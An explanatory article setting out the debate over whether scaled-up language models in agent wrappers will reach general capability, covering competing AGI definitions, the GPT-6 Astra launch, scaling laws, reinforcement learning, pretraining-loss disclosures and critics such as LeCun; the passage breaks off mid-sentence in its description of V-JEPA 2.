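# Will scaled-up language models with agent wrappers reach general capability? The competing predictions and how to test them

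## What do the two sides disagree about?

A machine has general capability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it can do nearly any intellectual task a competent person can do, or learn it about as quickly. The closest AI systems in 2026 are agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to be useful. An agent is an LLM running inside software that gives it tools and a memory. Researchers disagree about whether these agents will reach general capability. Those who hold the sufficiency view expect more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering to get them there. Those who hold the missing-ingredient view expect the agents to stall short of it until someone adds a further algorithmic idea.

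The dispute is hard to settle just by waiting, because two of its terms are loosely defined. People mean different things by "general", so they can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. They also mean different things by a "further idea", so both sides could claim the same success as support for their prediction.

### How a current agent works

Developers start with pretraining. They split a huge body of text, and often images, audio and computer code, into short units called tokens. The network reads a stretch of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the training text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody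 programs in rules of grammar or chemistry, but the network learns as much of either as helps it predict. The scale is now very large. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

After pretraining, a network only continues text. To make it solve problems, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward based on the results. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code with a suite of tests. For example, the model might write sixteen attempts at one problem. The program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make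 the token sequences in the passing attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at working through long chains of intermediate steps and detecting mistakes in them.

After training, the developer releases the model with its weights fixed. The model holds anything it then seems to learn from a user in its context, which is the text it is processing at the time. Researchers call this in-context learning. A new conversation starts with the same weights, and nothing carries over from the last one unless something outside the network has kept a record.

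Keeping such records is one job of the agent wrapper, ordinary software that engineers also call a scaffold or harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists the wrapper's functions as assembling the prompt, giving the model access to tools, managing memory and recovering from errors.

A game shows the division of labour clearly. ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, puts agents into small turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how Astra played one of these games, a maze with guards and moving patrols, in a wrapper that let it write and run its own code. One cycle of such a run goes roughly as follows.

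1. The wrapper assembles the context: the task, the current state of the board, the notes from earlier turns and a list of the available tools.
2. The model reads all this and produces text. Part of the text is reasoning, and part is a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a program that predicts where the patrols will go. (Astra had written such a program earlier in the game.)
3. The model cannot run anything itself. The wrapper recognises the request, runs the program on an isolated computer and adds the output to the context.
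4. The model reads the output and chooses a move, which the wrapper passes to the game. The new board comes back.
5. The model compares the new board with its prediction, for which Astra had written another small program. Suppose a guard has gone left where the prediction had it going right. The model corrects the rule, saves a note about the correction, and the cycle starts again with that note in the context.

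After enough cycles the context fills up, and some of it has to be dropped or condensed. Wrappers differ in what they keep, and this can change scores a lot. On the whole set of games, Astra scored 62.7% when only the notes it chose to keep carried over from step to step, and 99.9% when the wrapper also preserved its internal reasoning and condensed long histories.

During a game like the maze, the agent acquires a small library of software and notes that helps it play much better, but its weights do not change. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this is learning in the sense that general capability requires.

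### What "general" means

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns output, so a system could meet it either by learning new jobs quickly or by having been trained on every common job in advance. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out to Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The standard therefore changes as these do. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with the help of which tools, and these questions are hard to answer.

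ARC Prize rejects the economic test and defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* sets out the reasoning, which comes from a 2019 paper by François Chollet, one of its founders. A developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any given task, so a high score on that task is little evidence of how the system will handle the next one. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how much the tasks differed from that practice. By this measure, a program that learned a game in ten rounds scores far higher than one that needed ten million rounds to play equally well. In its current games, ARC Prize measures practice by the number of actions taken and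 compares it with the median among the people who completed the level.

A third approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Because each ability counts equally, a system that was perfect at everything else but stored nothing would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure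 human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation.

A system could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other. With years of office work in its training data, it might outperform people at most paid jobs and still be slow to learn anything its developers had not foreseen. A fast learner that knew no accountancy, law or medicine would fail the charter's test at first, though it might pass soon after.

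Some people use "AGI" more loosely, so that LLMs already qualify. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates generality from level of ability. The first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the large companies took up the term, disagrees. He says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas and Bach do not seem to differ about any fact here, only about whether to judge a system by what it can do or by how much it had to read to get there.

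### One set of results, several verdicts

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 made this disagreement public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, and closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He also said "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), but left readers to decide for themselves. Asked whether OpenAI was formally claiming AGI, Brockman stopped short of saying so and called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and wrote that AGI had arrived.

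ARC Prize, which ran the games OpenAI relied on, called the results a step change. But it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have closed, deterministic rules and the world does not. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games measure one part of intelligence, and that he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson went further, arguing that without a stable definition of AGI, the public evidence cannot establish the claim at all. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he thought it was "sort of" here.

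Some critics contested the numbers, but most of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI revised several published scores after the launch, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a set of workplace tasks.

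The charter's definition concerns work, and Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows. Neither score is compared with a human worker's, so they can't show that Astra outperforms people at most jobs, and 41.4% gives little reason to think it does. Astra looks far stronger under ARC Prize's definition, because it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but those levels come from one family of games and the definition covers "any skill". On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the result would depend heavily on the memory component, and so on whether a grader accepts a file of notes as storage. They chose to test abilities separately partly because a system can pass broad tasks by compensating for a weakness, which is what Astra's notes file appears to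 do.

Newer models do not solve the problem, because better scores would still be judged by the same three yardsticks. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Neon, all of which existed by November 2026.

### Who holds which view

People at one end expect the present course to lead to AGI. A post on John D. Cook's blog, *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, collects short, undated remarks by leading figures. Altman says that everything seen so far suggests it will happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests 2026 or 2027. Both remarks are about the trend, and neither man says there that no new ideas will be needed. Brockman also belongs at this end, with a qualification discussed below.

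Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, most clearly represents the middle position. He thinks that "maybe" one or two big innovations are still necessary, and says his lab's effort is half scaling and half innovation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform everything. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, takes what may be the most defensible position, saying only that "it's hard to know what we need".

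Others go further and want a system whose core is not today's LLM. The most prominent are Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They disagree about what should replace it.

These positions don't determine how soon someone expects AGI. Hassabis believes something is missing but expects researchers to find it soon. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year. He also sets a high standard for AGI, which Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* describes as the full cognitive range of the human brain.

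### What would count as a new ingredient

Around the release of GPT-4, some researchers said that LLMs needed something more. Developers have since added reasoning models and tool use, as the post on Cook's blog points out, but the two sides can still disagree about whether those researchers were right. Doubters can say that reinforcement learning on checkable problems was the missing ingredient, while believers in scale can say that the models are still the same kind of network with additional training. Examining the systems can't settle which description is right, and the two sides could have the same disagreement after every future advance.

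Both sides can adjust their views to fit new results. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that progress looks exponential from a distance but consists of paradigm shifts up close. His confidence in the curve therefore already assumes inventions that nobody has made yet. If the sufficiency view includes those inventions, it predicts only that researchers will keep having ideas, and the missing-ingredient camp would agree. That camp does something similar when it waits for an improvement to work and then names it as the missing ingredient. Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle, because Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture in the same interview and outsiders cannot be sure what went into it.

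This problem can be avoided by defining the current paradigm in advance. A workable definition is a pretrained LLM that is improved by reinforcement learning, runs in an agent wrapper, and keeps its weights fixed during use. Developers can change such a system at four layers. Neither camp has endorsed a list of what belongs to the paradigm, so the table below is reconstructed from the positions that members of each camp take.

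| Layer | What it is today | Sufficiency view: what leaves the paradigm | Missing-ingredient view: what leaves the paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network, usually a transformer | Very little, so long as the result is still a pretrained LLM | A design with different working parts, such as a separate module that predicts the effects of actions; a cheaper transformer does not count |
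| Training objective | Next-token prediction, then rewards for checkable tasks | Giving up next-token pretraining as the foundation | The same, or learning chiefly from the system's own experience; more of today's reinforcement learning does not count |
| Wrapper | Tools, notes, context management | Nothing | Nothing, provided the wrapper is general-purpose |
| Learning during use | In-context learning and saved notes; weights fixed | Disputed; for Brockman, nothing | Lasting changes to the model itself from experience |

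The wrapper row needs its condition because an engineer can put the solution to a task into the wrapper, so that the model is credited with the engineer's work. Chollet has a usable rule for his own benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He rules out wrappers that were built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, a maze-solver written by a human engineer would disqualify the result, while one that Astra wrote during the game counts as Astra's own work. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to succeed at its games even with the minimal wrapper.

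The two sides disagree most about learning during use. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether writing things down is the end state, or whether AGI has to wait for an LLM that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads have gone almost unreasonably far. Hassabis has named continual learning among the problems that researchers still have to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If a model updated its own weights every night from the day's work and became a competent colleague within a month, Hassabis would count that as one of the missing innovations, while Brockman would see it as a change in where memory is stored.

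The definition above follows Hassabis on this point, mainly because a developer can confirm or deny that a model's weights changed, but not that "real learning" took place. Some cases remain unclear under this definition. Developers already train new versions of their models every few months, partly on what they have learned from the old ones, and nobody regards that as learning on the job. If they did this every week and included each customer's own work in the training data, the weights would still literally be fixed during use, but the sufficiency camp would have a weak case for counting the result in its favor.

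## Why might more scale and better wrappers be enough?

LLMs get better at predicting text when developers train them with more computing power, or compute. The argument for the sufficiency view starts there and moves from better prediction to general capability in a few steps. Its defenders rarely write out all the steps in one place, but most versions reduce to these.

1. When developers increase a model's size and its training data, its prediction error, or loss, falls by an amount they can forecast.
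2. To lower its loss, a model has to capture more of the structure behind the text, including facts and the reasoning that the writers did.
3. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turn that structure into success at tasks.
4. Agent wrappers remove practical obstacles, such as having no tools or no notes.
5. So capability keeps broadening as developers keep scaling, until it covers nearly all intellectual work.

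The first four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. They imply that the systems will keep improving, but the conclusion is true only if that improvement extends to every ability that general capability requires, and does so before the money, chips or data run out.

### How loss falls with scale

Pretraining minimises loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model given the first three words assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39, and at a probability of 0.5 it falls to 0.69.

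In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, meaning the weights in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
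- A and a describe the penalty for having a finite model. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for finite data.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024). They recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The published error margins were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. They then refitted the constants.

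| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its model-size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075, which gives a loss of 1.974. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, to give 0.037, and divides the data term by 2.32, to give 0.032. The loss falls by 0.088, or about 4%, to 1.886. (The original constants would give a fall of 0.123.) Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training tokens, so this 4% reduction requires a hundred times as much compute. A second tenfold increase in both would lower the loss by only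 another 0.039.

The loss is an average per token, so a fall of 4% adds up over a long passage. Over 1,000 tokens, a fall of 0.088 per token means that the model gives the true text a probability about 10^38 times higher. How useful that improvement is depends on what the model had to learn to achieve it.

### Where the argument comes from

The general idea comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but they later lost to people using general methods that improved with more compute. He named two such methods, search and learning. He didn't say in the essay that LLMs are the right way to use the compute, and he has since sided with their critics, according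 to R&D World.

Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training larger versions of it will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to keep reducing the loss. A small model improves by learning which words are common and then how grammar works. After that, more and more of the remaining errors are in places where prediction requires knowledge or thought. For example, predicting the last line of a worked physics problem requires being able to do the calculation.

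Few tokens depend on a skill such as calculation, so a small fall in loss might go with a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.011.

The team that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 similarly views pretraining as compression, according to a summary by Weights & Biases. They reason that a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in the world that produced it. This is the strongest reason to believe the second premise, but it has two gaps. First, a perfect predictor would need all the relevant structure, but a real one can predict well using shallower patterns that usually work. Second, a model can learn only the structure that leaves traces in its data, and some skills, such as a craftsman's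 feel for wood, may leave very few.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, added the later steps in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He attributed progress to more compute, more efficient algorithms and what he called "unhobbling". Unhobbling means releasing ability a model already has by letting it reason step by step, giving it tools and putting it in a wrapper. He compared a raw model to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. His example was SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, of which GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% inside an agent wrapper. He concluded from these three trends that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

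Unhobbling is a useful idea but a slippery one, because nobody can measure latent ability separately from the changes that release it.

Dario Amodei restated the argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017. He still thought that a few things matter, chiefly raw compute, plenty of broad and good data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and that clever techniques matter much less. He also said that reinforcement learning was now scaling as pretraining had. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to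 happen across the industry". The January version is the most precise, and it covers only measurable skills.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Amodei's remark matters because most of the recent growth in training has been in methods other than next-token prediction. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its o1 model, showed that accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose with each multiplication of the compute the finished model used to answer, which researchers call test-time compute.

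With more test-time compute, a model can write a longer chain of reasoning, which gives it room to check its work and try another approach, or it can make several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including a right answer, but this only helps if there is a way to identify the right one. Either way, users pay for the extra compute on every question, whereas the developer pays for training once.

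Better training can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to solve a problem. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 outperformed the earlier o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens. GPT-5 could therefore finish two to five times as many problems with the same number of tokens.

The best public measurements of how reinforcement learning scales come from Devvrit Khatri and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time, they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. They could use the early part of a run to forecast the results of a much longer one. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning scales predictably, but a curve with a ceiling is much less encouraging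 than one that rises indefinitely. The argument for scale remains plausible because the ceiling can move. In their experiments, a larger model had a higher one.

Improving pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", Greg Brockman said, according to R&D World, because a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes when it later tries things and learns from the results. The sixteen-attempt training example supports this. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. If better pretraining raises its success rate to 5%, the chance is 56%.

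### How fast has measured capability grown?

Single benchmarks are poor at showing long trends, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100% on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability number and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula is roughly

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

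where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models from the years between them connect the two. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

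On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 (March 2023) and o1 scored 142.3 (December 2024), according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a best score of 173 among 242 models, so another model has since passed Astra. Epoch calculates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

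This is good evidence that progress has not stalled on the things people test, but much weaker evidence of breadth. Fitting one number to each model assumes that ability is one-dimensional, and a system could score 173 and still be unable to learn a job over several months, because hardly any benchmark lasts that long. The tests also leave little room to measure further progress. The same Epoch AI page lists best scores of 99% and 96% on two generations of ARC Prize's puzzles and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

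### What OpenAI disclosed about its base models

Until November 2026, outsiders could follow the leading models' benchmark scores but not their loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted code from the company's codebase that had been kept out of training, using log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss.

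GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the one that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (These losses are not comparable with the 1.97 calculated for Chinchilla, because OpenAI tested on different text.)

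Log-perplexity fell roughly seven times faster after early 2026 than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 as a base model, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from later stages of training.

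The disclosure therefore disproves the popular claim that pretraining had no room left for improvement. It doesn't confirm the scaling law, because OpenAI plotted loss against date, while the law relates loss to parameters and data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and compute investments, and a smaller part to automation.

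Zvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI and compute, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data to test on. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to guess, and the chart would understate the progress made around 2024. That could explain some of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026, which came long after the change.

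Two other companies have since published figures. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and its score of 0.819 was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic released a loss curve in December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

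### Loss is not task success

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released that curve partly to argue that loss is an incomplete guide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

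| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but the third-highest score, so loss was a poor predictor of how these models ranked.

This damages the sufficiency view less than it seems to. The argument never relied on pretraining alone, and the 22 points are what its third premise predicts. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is a fairer test of pretraining, because OpenAI trained neither to produce long reasoning. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points.

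A more serious problem is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes this about the abilities seen so far. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68–0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. One reason may be that many tasks need a long series of correct steps. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. A smooth improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability. But this explanation works only for abilities the model already has in an unreliable form, so it gives no reason to expect a completely missing ability to appear.

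A model can also be more intelligent without being more useful. Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many everyday ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work.

### Trends can end

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, objects that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, which held that chips double in complexity about every two years. "And Moore's Law ran out," he said in a talk covered by R&D World. As examples of the scaling trend fading, he cited Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay".

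Marcus's logic is sound, since the constants in Hoffmann's formula describe the models that DeepMind trained, and nothing guarantees that they hold for models thousands of times larger. But GPT-5 is a weak example. As Epoch AI has explained, OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, so it could not show what a larger training run would do. Epoch AI also found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Marcus was speaking in October 2025, before the 2026 fall in loss.

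That fall may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. If this is right, the fast rate reflects catching up and should ease. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one, so the next few models should help show which rate applies.

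### Compute and data may run short

Training compute for the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Fourfold growth multiplies compute by about a thousand in five years. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that limits on chips, power and the share of the economy spent on training will prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. Once compute growth slows, progress has to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expects the easy ones to have been found by then. He concludes that AGI will probably arrive either this decade or much later.

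Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined the supply of power, chips and data, and the delays in moving data between chips. It estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. That leaves room for a lot of scaling before the limit, and Patel's argument is about what happens after scaling reaches it.

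According to compute figures that Anthropic released in December, reported by IT之家, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that led the field, took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. Anthropic has evidently made its training much more efficient, so a limit on compute would not immediately limit capability. But this also makes "scale" a less accurate name for what is driving progress. Further progress then depends, like Brockman's exponential curve, on inventions that nobody has made yet.

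Data is the other constraint. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text. Models can also generate training material, most reliably in fields where a program can check it. Good environments for reinforcement learning, which people have to build, could also run short, according to Epoch AI.

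### Reinforcement learning may be a less efficient use of compute

In pretraining, a model gets a training signal from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens before getting a single pass-or-fail result. Ord calculated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training this way. Longer tasks make this worse. Patel points out that if an agent has to work for two hours before anyone can check the result, each training signal takes two hours of computing.

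Ord followed this with *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, so users have to pay for the improvement each time they run the model. The early gains were also unusually cheap. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds 9% to the total training cost if it starts at 1% of the budget, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half.

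However, some bits of information are more useful than others. Most of the effort in pretraining goes into details that don't matter for any task, while feedback on whether a proof is correct is directly relevant to a model's ability to prove things. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from the supposedly inefficient method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's essay in the Dwarkesh Podcast, accepts that models learn less than people do from each attempt. He expects developers to compensate by building many training environments, using a lot of compute where feedback is scarce, and deploying what one model has learned in all its copies. That would work best if skills learned in those environments carry over to tasks that have no training environment.

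## What do the doubters say is missing?

Both sides agree that today's agents have weaknesses. Defenders of the sufficiency view expect more training to remove them, while each doubter points to one that they expect to remain. The doubters disagree with each other about the cause, and so about what to add.

### LeCun: predicting the gist of a scene

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs handle sequences of symbols well but lack a world model, which he defines in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". He thinks they lack one because text leaves out most of what a child learns about objects by watching them. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models.

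LeCun supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives in full.

- **Text:** 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes each = 60 to 90 terabytes, or nearly 10^14 bytes.
- **Vision:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes a second = 115 terabytes, or just over 10^14 bytes.

By the age of four, a child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

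LeCun's multiplication is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By that measure, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, equal to 2.4 billion tokens of text, or about 24,000 long novels if a token is roughly a word, as LeCun assumes. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes and still grow up with full human intelligence. LeCun's figure for text may also be too low. He says 30 trillion tokens is almost everything public on the internet, but Epoch AI estimated 300 trillion, which would take up 900 terabytes. His conclusion is also about models trained only on text, and developers now train on images and video too.

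His objection to the way models learn from video is stronger. After the words "the ball rolled off the", an LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that predicts pixels also has to guess the position of each blade of grass, which is unpredictable and almost never matters. In a statement reprinted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI Labs argues that this is why generative models do poorly on real-world sensor data.

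LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene. The largest published test is in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta.

1. The procedure cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, their representation.
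3. A second copy of the encoder does the same for the whole clip, which supplies the right answers.
4. Another network, the predictor, receives the visible blocks' representation and the locations of the hidden blocks, and guesses the hidden blocks' representations.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guesses closer to the answers.

In symbols, it minimises

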